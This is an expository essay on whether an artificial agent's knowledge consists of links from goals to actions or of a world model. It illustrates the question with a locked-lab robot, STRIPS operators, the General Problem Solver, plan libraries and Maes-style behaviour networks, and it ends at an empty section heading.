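# Knowledge in artificial agents: links from goals to actions, or a model of the world

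## Agents, goals and the two accounts of knowledge

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and selects actions, and whose behaviour people can assess against goals. Warehouse robots, chess programs and language models that book flights are all agents, and a thermostat barely qualifies. An agent that reliably reaches its goals must in some sense know something about its surroundings. Researchers disagree about what that knowledge consists of, but most of their views are close to one of two accounts.

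On one account, an agent's knowledge is a stock of links from goals to actions. Each link stores the fact that, under a given condition, an action has a consequence that serves a goal. Knowing how to get through a locked door, for example, means having a link from wanting the door open to turning the key. Newell (1981) came close to this view in *The Knowledge Level* when he suggested that each pairing of a goal with an action, in a given state of the world, could count as one element of knowledge. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint (2021) considered a simpler version, on which knowledge exists wherever something takes effective, goal-directed action, but came to think it was incomplete.

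The rival account identifies knowledge with a world model, an internal structure that the agent uses to predict what follows from its actions and so work out what to do. The predictions do not depend on the agent's goal. To know about the door is to be able to predict what happens if one turns the key, pushes without turning it, or walks away, whether one wants to get in or to keep others out. *World model*, a reference entry on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of what agents are), says that an agent must be able to predict the outcomes of the actions open to it to achieve any kind of goal robustly. The entry adds that a model should be the same type of object as the world, with some allowance for error.

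### A robot outside a locked lab

A small example illustrates the vocabulary. A robot moves between a hall, a store and a lab, and both the store and the lab open off the hall. The lab door is locked and the key is in the store. The robot has five actions: go to store, go to hall, take key, unlock, and enter lab. The lab door opens from the inside without a key, so the robot can always get back to the hall. No action relocks the door or puts the key down.

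A state is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment. This robot's state consists of its location, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is locked, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. Starting in the hall, without the key and with the door locked, the robot can reach only seven of the 12 through its own actions. A colleague with a second key could bring about any of the other five, such as the robot standing in the lab behind a locked door. The robot observes its whole state, but many agents do not and have to act on the history of what they have seen and done.

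The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′, given the present state s and the action taken a. Nothing in the robot's world happens by chance, so every action in every state leads to one next state with probability 1.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as any approximation of the transition function whose error stays within a fixed bound. They distinguish this from another common use of the term, for an internal representation of the present state alone. A robot that registers that the lab door is locked represents a state, but it has a world model in their sense only if it can also predict that unlocking the door will change that state. Other papers use the term more loosely. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that papers may report strong progress under one reading of the term and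 be impossible to compare under another. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires the model to cover hidden parts of the state and the way observations arise from them, as well as the transition function, though these extra requirements add nothing for a robot that observes everything.

A goal is a condition the agent is meant to bring about, such as "be in the lab", or an ordered series of conditions, such as "hold the key, then be in the hall". A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state or history. A goal-conditioned policy also takes the goal as an input, so the same robot in the same state may act differently for different goals. With the goal held fixed, a goal-conditioned policy is an ordinary policy, as *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) makes explicit.

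Planning, in the widest sense, is computing what to do from stored knowledge of what actions bring about. Reinforcement learning specialists tend to use the word more narrowly. The lecture slides *Model-Based RL* define planning as any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy, which builds the world-model account into the definition. In either sense, planning is attractive because the agent doesn't need to try things out. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes this as virtual jumping, in which the algorithm deduces what an action would do in some state without the robot having to be there, so it can solve the whole problem before the robot moves.

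Reinforcement learning is learning from reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into two kinds by whether the learner estimates a model. A model-based learner uses its data to estimate the transition function and the rewards, then plans on the estimate. A model-free learner learns a policy or a value function directly. A value function stores estimates of the future reward, or the chance of reaching a goal, from a state or from an action in that state. Q-learning, the best-known model-free method, stores one such estimate for each pair of state and action. Some authors also apply "model-based" to a system whose designers supply the complete transition function, so the system does not have to learn it.

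### The same knowledge written three ways

There are at least three ways to write down what the robot needs in order to get into the lab. The most literal is a table with one entry for each action in each state, giving the state that results. Twelve states and five actions make 60 entries, of which these are four:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| hall, no key, locked | go to store | store, no key, locked |
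| hall, no key, locked | enter lab | hall, no key, locked |
| store, no key, locked | take key | store, key held, locked |
| hall, key held, locked | unlock | hall, key held, unlocked |

When the robot tries something that cannot work, such as entering through a locked door, its state stays the same. This is the case for 43 of the table's 60 entries, and the other 17 record a change. The table is the full transition function, and it is this small only because an action taken in a given state always has the same result. If results depended on chance, each entry would need a probability for each of the 12 possible next states, 720 numbers in all.

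A policy for the single goal "be in the lab" is shorter. It needs 12 entries, one per state, some of which share a row here:

| State | Action |
|---|---|
| hall, no key, locked | go to store |
| store, no key, locked | take key |
| store, key held, locked | go to hall |
| hall, key held, locked | unlock |
| hall, unlocked, with or without key (2 states) | enter lab |
| store, unlocked, with or without key (2 states) | go to hall |
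| lab, whatever the key and door (4 states) | enter lab, which changes nothing |

From the starting state, this takes the robot to the lab in five actions, the fewest possible. The entries contain no information about what actions do, and the policy works for only one goal. A table that covered each of the 12 states as a goal would have 144 entries, more than twice as many as the transition table.

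The last way is to write one statement for each action, giving its condition and its consequence:

| Action | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| go to store | in the hall | in the store |
| go to hall | none | in the hall |
| take key | in the store, key not held | key held |
| unlock | in the hall, key held | door unlocked |
| enter lab | in the hall, door unlocked | in the lab |

Planners call the condition a precondition and the consequence an effect. The format comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which did the planning for Shakey, one of the first robots built with AI methods. By convention, whatever the consequence does not mention stays as it was. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a textbook treatment of a very similar robot, calls this the STRIPS assumption. Without it, we could not tell from the statement about unlocking whether the robot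 still holds the key afterwards, or is still in the hall. With this assumption and the rule that an action changes nothing when its condition fails, anyone can regenerate all 60 entries of the table from the five statements.

The textbook argues against writing out the full table, using the example of a robot that delivers coffee and mail between four locations and has 64 states. There are usually too many states to list, a small change to the world means rewriting everything, and the table hides regularities, such as the fact that most actions don't affect whether anyone wants coffee. The locked-lab robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. Adding a battery that may be charged or flat doubles its table to 120 entries, even before adding an action for recharging, while the five statements need at most one extra condition each.

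### Why brevity settles nothing

The five statements are short, practical and organised around actions. If one starts from the goal, they can naturally be read as links, each connecting something wanted to something the robot can do. The goal is for the robot to be in the lab. Entering the lab achieves this if the robot is in the hall and the door is unlocked. The door is locked, so the robot needs to unlock it, which requires the key. It can get the key by taking it, provided it is in the store.

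But one can start from the action instead. For any of the 12 states and any of the five actions, checking the condition and applying the consequence gives the next state. The statements can therefore be used to predict what follows from actions whatever the goal, as a world model does. None of them lists being in the lab as a goal. "Key held" serves a goal only because another statement lists it as a condition, and a robot with no use for the lab could store the same five statements. Such statements, which planners call operators, are perhaps best regarded as a mixed form.

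Counting entries does not distinguish the two. The robot's Q-learning table would have 60 entries, as many as its transition table, but each would hold an estimate of reward rather than a next state. The count also depends on how the actions are named. The result of the delivery robot's "move clockwise" action depends on where the robot starts, so STRIPS needs four statements to describe it. The locked-lab robot needs only five statements partly because its movements are named after their destinations.

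### Three separate questions

Much of the argument between the two accounts mixes up three questions: what knowledge is, how an agent should store it, and what an observer can infer about it from the agent's behaviour. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

*Knowledge and Acting*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines knowledge as information about a domain that is used for acting in that domain. It contrasts this with the philosophers' definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In an AI system, it says, knowledge need not be true, and its only justification is that it is useful. An engineer could accept this definition, which seems to favor links, and still store the information as a transition function on the grounds that this is the most useful form. Someone who thinks of knowledge as an accurate picture of the world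 could, just as consistently, build a robot that runs on the 12-entry policy because looking up an entry is fast.

Newell was more deliberate than most in separating what an agent knows from how it encodes that knowledge. For him, knowledge is whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent such that its behaviour follows from a principle of rationality: if the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. The encoding belongs to a lower level of description, that of symbols and programs. He even denied that any physical structure in the agent is identical to its knowledge. A table listing the knowledge as goals, states and actions would have to be infinite for an agent in the real world, because there is no limit in advance to the facts about even a chess position that might bear on the next move. A capable agent therefore has to generate the entries as it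 needs them. Newell allowed that agents with finite knowledge could exist but thought they would be extraordinarily limited, as the locked-lab robot is.

Suppose one robot follows the 12-entry policy and another uses the five statements to plan the shortest route each time. When told to get to the lab, both go to the store, take the key, return to the hall, unlock the door and enter. An observer who follows Newell will ascribe the same knowledge to both robots and correctly predict what both do on this errand. But the observer can't tell from these five actions which robot has a record of what unlocking does.

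Richer observations may reveal more. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent competently pursues a wide range of goals, then under certain assumptions its choices determine an approximation of the transition function. The theorem concerns the information in the agent's policy and does not establish that the agent has a separate component that it consults before acting. The researchers accordingly conclude that learning such a policy is informationally equivalent to learning a model.

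It is easy to confuse the questions, in either direction. Someone who argues that the robot must carry a map because it gets into the lab from every starting state is inferring what it stores from what it does, without showing how one follows from the other. It is also a mistake to conclude that a robot does not know how the lock works because no part of it predicts anything, since this assumes that knowledge is a model, which is the point in dispute.

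## The case that knowledge consists of links from goals to actions

On the link account, knowing something means having internal structure that leads from a goal, through conditions and expected consequences, to a suitable action. The robot outside the locked lab knows how to deal with the lock if, whenever its goal is to have the door unlocked and it is in the hall with the key, its internal structure selects unlocking because of what unlocking brings about. We can write such a link as (g, c, a, e), where g is the goal, c the condition, a the action and e the consequence.

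An agent may work out the links as it needs them instead of storing them in a list, and Newell thought any capable agent must do so. The controversial part of the thesis is that an agent with no way to get from its goals to actions has no knowledge, however much information it stores.

The thesis has no founding text, and it is hard to find anyone who defends all of it. In psychology, the closest concept to such a link is probably the "means-end-readiness" of Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes at Berkeley. *Edward Chace Tolman* (Ritchie, 1964) reprints a sketch in which Tolman explains the idea. An animal first learns to expect that responding to a particular sign with a particular behaviour will lead to a particular goal. It also acquires a general readiness to treat signs of that type as leading to goals of that type, and carries this readiness into new situations. Tolman insisted,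 though, that each of these units belongs to a larger field of them, and psychologists mostly remember him for the idea that rats form mental maps.

*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, counts it as knowledge that a certain sequence of actions reliably books a flight on a certain website, provided someone states this so that another agent can use it. The paper classes a model's confident prediction as only a judgment. The flight example resembles the link thesis, but the paper's definition also admits information that has nothing to do with action, as long as it is organised, reusable and worth keeping for others.

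### Correspondence is too common

On one view, an agent has knowledge when part of it corresponds to the world, as a map corresponds to a territory. Information theory makes this precise. A part M of the agent corresponds to the world W to the extent that learning the state of M would reduce our uncertainty about W. This reduction is the mutual information, I(M; W) = H(W) − H(W | M), where H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose the lab door is as likely to be locked as not, and one cell in the robot's memory is always 1 when the door is locked and 0 when it isn't. If W is the state of the door and M is the cell, then H(W) is 1 and H(W | M) is 0, so the cell carries one bit of information about the door.

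But the shelf in the store does just as well. If dust had settled around the key, a bare outline on the shelf shows that somebody has taken it, yet nobody would say that the shelf knows this.

Flint supports this point with more extreme examples. A rock in orbit absorbs light reflected from the Earth, so the arrangement of its particles comes to depend in minute detail on what has happened on Earth. A video camera that records for long enough also corresponds to its surroundings. Counting only digital storage would exclude the rock but not the camera, which by this measure would know far more than a person who watched the same events and understood them.

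Defining knowledge as a correspondence that yields predictions would exclude a chemistry textbook, which predicts nothing on its own, though it would be odd to say that it contains no knowledge of chemistry. If we allow a reader to do the predicting, the rock would also count as having knowledge, since a sufficiently intelligent reader could work out a good deal of chemistry from it. Flint imagines an alien object that lands on Earth bearing a theory of spaceship design, laid out so that any intelligent species could decode it. A data recorder that has drifted through space might hold enough raw measurements for a brilliant reader to derive the same theory. Neither object can predict anything unaided, and the recorder probably matches the universe in finer detail, but there still seems to be an important difference between them.

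Flint has a practical reason to resist the idea that rocks and cameras know things, which is that it matters whether a machine can act on the information it has. If a robot vacuum cleaner had acquired a sophisticated knowledge of human psychology, its owner would want to be told and might well switch it off. The owner would be much less alarmed to learn that it had stored some videos of people, even if someone could in principle extract the same knowledge from them.

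A supporter of links can easily explain all this by saying that neither the rock nor the recorder connects anything to a goal. Flint doesn't adopt this explanation. He agrees that knowledge gives us the capacity to achieve our goals despite obstacles, but thinks this restates the question, because we still want to know what sort of structure provides that capacity. He also rejects defining knowledge by action, arguing that a map lost at sea before anyone used it would still have held knowledge. He roughly describes human knowledge as evidence organised and compressed into a form useful for planning towards a variety of goals, a description that fits a world model at least as well as it fits a set of links.

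I think we should therefore read the argument narrowly.

This argument defeats the view that correspondence alone is knowledge, but a world model does more than correspond to the world. The robot's 60-entry table gives the next state for any state and action, which no rock does. A printed copy of the table would be as inert as the textbook, but so would a printed list of links from goals to actions.

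### A rat buried in thought

Edwin Guthrie, a psychologist at the University of Washington, had a different objection to maps. Tolman explained what a rat does in a maze by what it has come to expect. Guthrie argued that signs, in this theory, produce cognition in the rat but not action, so "the rat is left buried in thought" and the theory doesn't explain how it gets to the food.

*Images and Plans*, the first chapter of a 1960 book by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, sides with Tolman but quotes this passage and largely concedes the point. Tolman's camp had thought it obvious that a hungry rat that knows where the food is will go there and eat. But the chapter argues that something still has to bridge the gap from knowledge to action. It also retells a story that Karl Lashley told Wolfgang Köhler, who credited chimpanzees with grasping the whole layout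 of a problem. Lashley had attended the opening of a magnificent steel bridge in Alaska, at the end of nine miles of road cut through cliffs, and had found only dense forest and a few bear trails on the far side.

In the link account, the knowledge itself connects a goal to an action. An agent that has a link and wants the link's goal therefore already has an action to take.

Tolman had an answer, as a dispute from 1937 shows. Rats had learned to pull in a pan of food by a string. Guthrie, in *Tolman on Associative Learning*, argued that the trainers had enticed the rats to pull by drawing the pan away while they ate, jiggling the string or smearing it with food. After that, he said, hunger and the sight of the string were enough to set off the same movement. Tolman's explanation needed an expectation and also a rule, which Guthrie quotes, that an animal with an expectation tends to treat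 the nearer object in whatever way lets it reach or avoid the more distant one. Guthrie thought both were unnecessary. Tolman, in *A Reply to Professor Guthrie*, maintained that the rats pulled the string because they had already acquired the expectation.

Whoever was right about the rats, Tolman's rule does produce action, and one such rule can serve every goal. AI designers use similar rules. In *Acting with Reasoning*, a section of the textbook that defines knowledge by its use in acting, the agent chooses what to do by combining its knowledge base with its observations, goals and abilities. A robot with the 60-entry table and a search procedure will reach the lab as surely as one with links from goals to actions.

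Links, like a map, don't produce behaviour by themselves. Some mechanism has to register which goal is active, check the conditions, and choose between links that lead to different actions. Guthrie's objection shows that knowledge needs such a mechanism to produce behaviour, and this is true on both accounts. The accounts differ in how much the mechanism has to do, which is an engineering difference and gives little reason to deny that the map was knowledge.

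### Knowledge as an explanation of action

When the robot leaves the hall and comes back with the key, we naturally explain this by saying it wanted to get into the lab and knew where the key was. Newell defined knowledge by its role in such explanations. He described it as a potential for generating action, and found it unclear in what sense a system could have knowledge if we could not treat it as rational. This is the best support for the link thesis from a major figure in AI.

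It falls short of the thesis for two reasons. First, a thing need not consist of what it explains. We ascribe knowledge to an agent to explain its actions, just as we ascribe charge to a battery to explain why a lamp lights up, but the charge does not consist of links to lamps. Second, some of what Newell wrote counts against the thesis. He kept an agent's goals distinct from its main body of knowledge, insisted that knowledge is about the world, and held that if an agent can act on some truth about the world, any candidate structure for its knowledge must contain that truth. In his account, an agent's processing generates the pairings of goals with actions from its knowledge.

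He also admitted that knowledge often fails to settle what an agent will do. His example is a short story by Frank Stockton, in which a princess knows that a tiger waits behind one door and her rival behind the other, and signals to her lover which to open. Even if we knew everything she knew, we could not tell which door she chose. The link account handles this fairly well, because the princess has one link for saving her lover and another for keeping him from her rival, and the two lead to different signals.

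Conflicts between goals do cause problems for a cruder version of the account, in which knowledge is just a collection of goals paired with actions. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) argues that goals combine with one another and with new knowledge about the world, but that combining the behaviours that are rational for each goal does not in general give rational behaviour. The locked-lab robot would face this problem if a colleague had unlocked the door, the robot were in the hall, the key were still in the store, and the robot wanted to be in the lab holding the key. The shortest way to be in the lab is to enter it, but the shortest way to hold the key is to go to the store. Newell's rule for joint goals is to choose an action that serves both, and here no action is on both shortest routes.

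If the robot alternates between its two policies, it will enter the lab, step back into the hall toward the key, enter the lab again, and so on forever. To avoid this loop, it has to consider the consequences of its actions. Fetching the key puts it outside the lab, but entering the lab doesn't make it drop the key, so it should get the key first. It therefore needs c and e as well as g and a.

### Only the distinctions that matter

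An agent needs to represent only the differences between situations that affect its choices. For the goal of being in the lab, the robot's policy sorts its 12 states into five groups, one for each action. Once the door is unlocked, for example, whether the robot holds the key no longer affects which action it takes.

*Knowledge is Freedom*, a forum post, turns this idea into a definition.

*Knowledge is Freedom* starts from the set P of policies that an agent could carry out, and treats a fact as a function φ that assigns each possible environment one of several values. The agent knows the fact if it can make its policy depend on the fact's value. More exactly, for any choice of policies in P, one for each value, the combined policy that follows whichever one matches the actual value must also be in P. For example, a robot that could carry out "unlock" and "enter lab" knows whether the door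 is locked only if it could also carry out "unlock if the door is locked, and enter if not".

This definition captures something important, since the dust on the shelf gives the shelf no choices. The post acknowledges that it also has strange results. An agent with only one possible action knows everything, because it has no policies to combine. An agent with two or more can never know its own action, because it would have to be able to follow the policy of doing whatever it does not do. The definition's main limitation for the link thesis is that it includes neither goals nor consequences. A robot could make its behaviour depend on the state of the door without storing anything about what unlocking does.

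*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) argues that an agent's goals determine what counts as a state. A person trying to cross a busy road should represent the crossing and the pedestrian signal, while the same person hailing a taxi should represent which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. The paper takes inspiration from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of around the seventh century, who held that we class different objects as cups because each can serve our purpose of drinking.

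The formal version defines an experience as a sequence of actions and observations. A goal is a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences, and a "telic state" is a class of distributions that are equally preferred under that goal. If you only want to walk to the park, all routes that get you there are equivalent. If you also want coffee on the way, you have to separate the routes that pass your favourite café from those that don't.

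This makes a good case that useful representations depend on goals. But to determine how likely a policy is to produce a given experience, Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, and they don't address how it acquires one. The predictions therefore come from this model, and the goal only determines how they are grouped. The café example also shows that the approach simplifies less as goals are added, because each new goal can split old groups. If our robot must sometimes bring the key back to the hall, it can no longer ignore whether it is holding the key.

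### Habits, reactive robots and knowing how

The link thesis differs from the view that knowledge is a set of habits. *Guthrie's Learning Principle* gives a pure version of that view, in which a movement that has accompanied a combination of stimuli will tend to follow when the combination recurs. The principle includes neither goals nor consequences. A robot that learned this way might turn the key at the sight of the door whether or not its goal was to go in.

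Tolman's group found it hard to state the difference between an expectation and a habit. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, admitted that earlier statements of the theory had in effect defined expecting food at a place as a tendency to run down the practised path when hungry, which is just a habit. They proposed a stricter test, by which a rat expects food at a place if, when the practised path is blocked and others are open, it takes the one that points straight to that place.

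Researchers trained 56 rats to cross a round table, go through an alley and follow a path that turned left, then right, then right again to the food. After five runs from the start, they blocked the alley, removed the rest of the old route and added 12 long paths fanning out from the table, along with six shorter ones. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 took the one that ended four inches from where the food had been. Random choice among the long paths would have sent about four there. Only 9% took either of the two paths closest to the old one. The rats may have been running towards a lamp that stood behind the food. The researchers replied that only five rats took the two paths on either side of the popular one, although the lamp looked much the same from those.

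The other 34 rats showed no clear sign of the expectation, so the result is hardly decisive. Still, neither habits nor narrow links easily explain it. If a rat has stored only that the alley leads to food, it has nothing to guide it when the alley is blocked. A broader link, from wanting to be at a place to heading towards it, would explain the result, but the rat would also need to store where the place is, and that begins to look like part of a map.

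The roboticist Rodney Brooks went much further than the link thesis. From the mid-1980s he built robots out of layers that connected sensing fairly directly to movement. One layer might avoid obstacles while another made the robot wander about. He argued that a robot does better to use the world as its own model than to store a representation of it. A link is a representation, because it stores a condition and a consequence. The designer of a Brooks-style robot knows why it should turn away from a wall, but the robot need not store anything about what turning away achieves. Later behaviour networks are closer to the link thesis, because they attach conditions and consequences to each behaviour.

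Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing truths about it. If acting intelligently always required consulting a truth first, then consulting that truth intelligently would require consulting another, and so on without end. For Ryle, people who know how to play chess have an ability, whether or not they can state any principles. But the link about the lock contains something that one could write down as a truth, that turning this key in this lock unlocks the door. This is closer to the view of Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who argued against Ryle in 2001 that to know how to do something is to know, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to do it. Ryle's regress could still arise in an agent designed around links, because if the robot needed a further link before it could use any link, it would never act.

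### A link can be false

The most obvious reply to the link thesis is that the consequence in a link can be false. If someone changes the lock, a link that pairs unlocking with an unlocked door becomes false, even if the robot has no goal of entering the lab that day. Having the link is then not enough for knowing how to open the door. The link also has to match the world, so the correspondence that Flint's rock seemed to discredit is necessary, even if it is not sufficient.

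A supporter of this view has to keep the action's consequence as part of the link. Without it, the link would be a habit or an entry in a policy, which can be unsuitable but not false. The robot also could not notice that unlocking had failed, or work out what to do when two goals conflict.

A better response is to explain truth in terms of action. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested something like this in 1927. If a chicken avoids a certain kind of caterpillar, we might say that its belief that those caterpillars are poisonous just is a set of actions that are useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous. On this view, the match with the world matters because success depends on it. But a false link can also lead to success. Suppose the robot's link falsely records that turning the key signals a colleague, who then opens the door. The robot still gets in every time. Anyone who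 defines knowledge purely by usefulness has to say that this robot knows how the lock works, but most of us would say that it knows only what to do.

A link's truth also depends partly on the agent. For example, turning the key unlocks the door for a robot with a good enough gripper. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* recommends recording any dependence on a particular model or tool among the conditions, so that later systems can separate knowledge about the environment from advice about how an old agent should operate. This is sensible, but it relies on being able to separate the knowledge about the environment and pass it on to an agent with other abilities.

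This doesn't force the link theorist to accept a complete model of the world. A robot whose only link is about the lock stores one claim about one action, and nothing about pushing the door or walking away. But that claim, (c, a, e), is exactly what a planner's operator contains, and it is true or false regardless of the robot's goal. The link differs from a small piece of a world model only in that it also includes a goal.

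## How agents built from links choose what to do

Researchers have built agents around links from goals to actions since the late 1950s, but few of these agents store all of (g, c, a, e). Some record only which action suits which goal, while others add the condition or the consequence. A programmer or another part of the system has to supply whatever the links leave out.

### The General Problem Solver's table

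Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957. GPS compared the present state with the goal, picked out a difference between them, and looked in a table for an operator (an action, in their vocabulary) that tends to reduce differences of that kind. For the robot outside the locked lab, the table would be:

| Difference | Operator |
|---|---|
| not in the lab | enter lab |
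| not in the hall | go to hall |
| not in the store | go to store |
| key not held | take key |
| door locked | unlock |

The robot is not in the lab, so GPS would try "enter lab". Each unmet condition becomes a subgoal, which leads GPS back through "unlock" and "take key" to "go to store", which the robot can do immediately. GPS would then work through the unfinished subgoals in reverse order until the robot was in the lab.

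Each row of GPS's table contains only a goal and an action. GPS got the actions' conditions and results from separate definitions of the operators. It applied the operators to symbolic descriptions of a problem, not to the world itself, so the table guided a search through a model.

GPS also had to choose which difference to tackle first. Suppose the robot has to unlock the door from the hall, but it is in the store and has not picked up the key. If GPS deals with the location first, the robot goes to the hall and then has to come back for the key. GPS avoided some of this waste by tackling the hardest differences first. George Ernst and Newell reported in 1969 that it had solved 11 kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi and symbolic integration, but people had to supply the differences and rank them by difficulty for each kind.

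### Plan libraries

Belief-desire-intention agents use links with more in them. The best-known early example is the Procedural Reasoning System, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987. Its programmers write a library of plans, each with a triggering goal, a context condition and a body, which is a series of actions and subgoals. A small library for the robot might be:

| Triggering goal | Context | Body |
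|---|---|---|
| be in the lab | door unlocked | go to hall, enter lab |
| be in the lab | door locked | achieve "key held", go to hall, unlock, enter lab |
| hold the key | in the hall | go to store, take key |

When a goal arises, the agent finds the plans triggered by that goal, discards any whose context condition is false, and commits to one of the rest. It chooses a plan for a subgoal only when it reaches that subgoal, so the choice reflects what it believes at that point. This is fast because the agent never searches through possible futures. The method also suits work that already has written procedures, such as handling faults in the Space Shuttle's thrusters, one of the system's early applications.

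This library gets the robot from the hall into the lab in the usual five actions. But suppose the robot starts in the store, next to the key but not holding it, with the lab locked. The plan for a locked door sets up the goal of holding the key, and the only plan for that goal requires the robot to be in the hall. No plan applies, so the robot gives up. The library doesn't record that taking the key results in holding it, and the robot has no way to work this out. A programmer can easily add a fourth plan, but only after noticing the gap.

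### Behaviour networks

Pattie Maes, then at MIT, described links that do record consequences in *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989). She treated an agent as a collection of "competence modules" that compete to act, with no central planner. Each module lists the propositions that must be true before it can run (its condition list), those it is expected to make true (its add list), and those it is expected to make false (its delete list). *Adaptive Action Selection* (Maes, 1991) compares these lists to STRIPS operators. Her example is a robot that sands boards. Its module for picking up a board requires a board within reach and an empty hand, adds "board in hand", and deletes both conditions.

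The lists determine three kinds of link between modules. A predecessor link runs from a module to any module that could make one of its missing conditions true, for example from sanding the board to picking it up. A successor link runs the opposite way. A conflicter link runs from a module to any module that would undo one of its conditions, for example from sanding the board to putting it down.

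Every module has an activation level, a number that represents how strong a candidate it currently is. The observed situation adds activation to modules whose conditions are true, and goals add activation to modules that would achieve them. Protected goals, which the agent has already achieved and should keep, remove activation from modules that would undo them. Activation then spreads along the links. A module that can't run yet passes some to its predecessors, one that can run passes some to its successors, and every module takes some away from its conflicters.

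*Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (Tyrrell, 1993) restates Maes's rules for how much a module's activation changes. In the table below, B is the module whose activation changes, A is another module, with activation α, and p is the proposition that connects B to A, to a goal or to the situation.

| When | Change in B's activation |
|---|---|
| p is true and on B's condition list | + φ / nm |
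| p is a goal of strength g and on B's add list | + γg / nm |
| p is a protected goal of strength g and on B's delete list | − δg / nm |
| A cannot run, p is one of its missing conditions, and p is on B's add list | + α / nm |
| A can run, p is false, and p is on A's add list and B's condition list | + sα / nm |
| p is true and on A's condition list and B's delete list | − kα / nm |

Here m is the length of B's list that contains p, and n is the number of modules with p on the same kind of list. The designer chooses φ, γ and δ. Successor links pass on the fraction s, which grows with φ, and conflicter links take away the fraction k, which grows with δ.

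In each cycle, a module's new activation is r × (old activation + gains − losses). The factor r is the same for every module and keeps the average activation at a fixed level, π. A module qualifies to act if all its conditions are true and its activation exceeds a threshold θ. The qualifying module with the highest activation acts, and its activation then drops to zero. If no module qualifies, the program lowers the threshold by 10% and runs another cycle.

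### The locked-lab robot as a network

Each of the robot's five actions becomes a module with the same conditions and consequences it had as an operator. For example, going to the store requires "in the hall", adds "in the store" and deletes "in the hall". The only goal is "in the lab", with strength 1, and the parameters are φ = 12, γ = 40, s = 0.3, π = 20 and θ = 20. Setting δ and k to zero switches off the conflicter links and keeps the arithmetic short. All activations start at zero. After every cycle they average 20 across the five modules, so they add up to 100.

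In the first cycle, entering the lab receives 40 from the goal and 2 from the situation, because one of its two conditions, being in the hall, is true. The situation also gives 6 to taking the key, 4 to going to the store and 2 to unlocking. Multiplying these by 100/54 gives the first row:

| Cycle | Go to store | Take key | Unlock | Enter lab | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 78 | 20.0 |
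| 2 | 9 | 9 | 34 | 48 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 20 | 34 | 37 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 13 | 25 | 30 | 32 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 18 | 26 | 26 | 30 | 13.1 |

The activation of going to the hall stays at zero because the robot is already there. Activation flows backward from entering the lab to unlocking, then to taking the key, then to going to the store. Of these four actions, only going to the store can run, and its activation exceeds the threshold in the fifth cycle.

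Once the robot is in the store, the threshold returns to 20. After one cycle, taking the key reaches 25.4 and going to the hall reaches 22.5, so the robot takes the key. It then returns to the hall, unlocks the door and enters, choosing each action in one cycle.

An observer could reasonably describe this as planning, though no part of the network stores the sequence. In *Behavior-Based Artificial Intelligence*, Maes (1993) contrasts static "knowledge structures" with modules that actively produce behaviour. She accepts that an observer may see goals and plans in the behaviour but be unable to trace them to particular structures inside the agent. Her modules still contain much the same statements about actions as a planner's operators.

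### Loops, and how to break them

The robot only narrowly chose to take the key. If the starting threshold is raised from 20 to 30 and nothing else changes, the robot still goes to the store, but no module there reaches 30 in the first cycle, so the threshold falls to 27. In the next cycle, the module for going to the hall reaches 28.2, while the module for taking the key falls to 23.0, so the robot returns to the hall without the key. It then goes back to the store and repeats this loop forever.

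Going to the hall wins because it receives activation from both unlocking and entering the lab, which require the agent to be in the hall when it isn't there yet. Taking the key receives activation only from unlocking and the situation. Nothing in the network records that the key has to come first. Maes presents a higher threshold as a way to make a network more thoughtful, since activation spreads further before the agent acts, but in this case the further spreading leads to a worse choice.

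Conflicter links exist partly to prevent such mistakes. Taking the key requires the robot to be in the store, so with the links switched on, that action would weaken going to the hall. But unlocking and entering the lab both require the robot to be in the hall, so at the start they would weaken going to the store, which is the right first step.

Bradley Rhodes describes the same problem in *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* (1995), with a module for putting a ball in a box. The agent may go to the box first, leave it to get the ball, and turn back towards the box before reaching the ball. Rhodes's solution is to order each module's conditions, so that the module sends no activation towards a later condition until the earlier ones are true. If unlocking lists "key held" before "in the hall", and entering the lab lists "door unlocked" before "in the hall", then neither module sends the robot back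 to the hall too soon, and the loop disappears at either threshold. This works because the designer has worked out how the actions interfere with each other and stored the answer in the links.

Maes tried a more general approach, in which a second network of nine modules monitors the first and adjusts its parameters. For example, one module lowers the threshold when the first network takes longer to choose than its environment takes to change, and another raises it when the network chooses too quickly. Two more deal with deadlocks, in which activations have stopped changing and no module can reach the threshold. None of the nine is specifically for loops, although Maes reports that the second network easily diagnosed both loops and deadlocks.

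To test it, she gave the first network random parameters in several very different applications and ran the two networks together until the second stopped intervening, which happened fairly quickly each time. But she measured success by whether the second network had stopped detecting problems, which is a weak test of whether the agent was acting well, and the paper gives no scores.

### Too many tools

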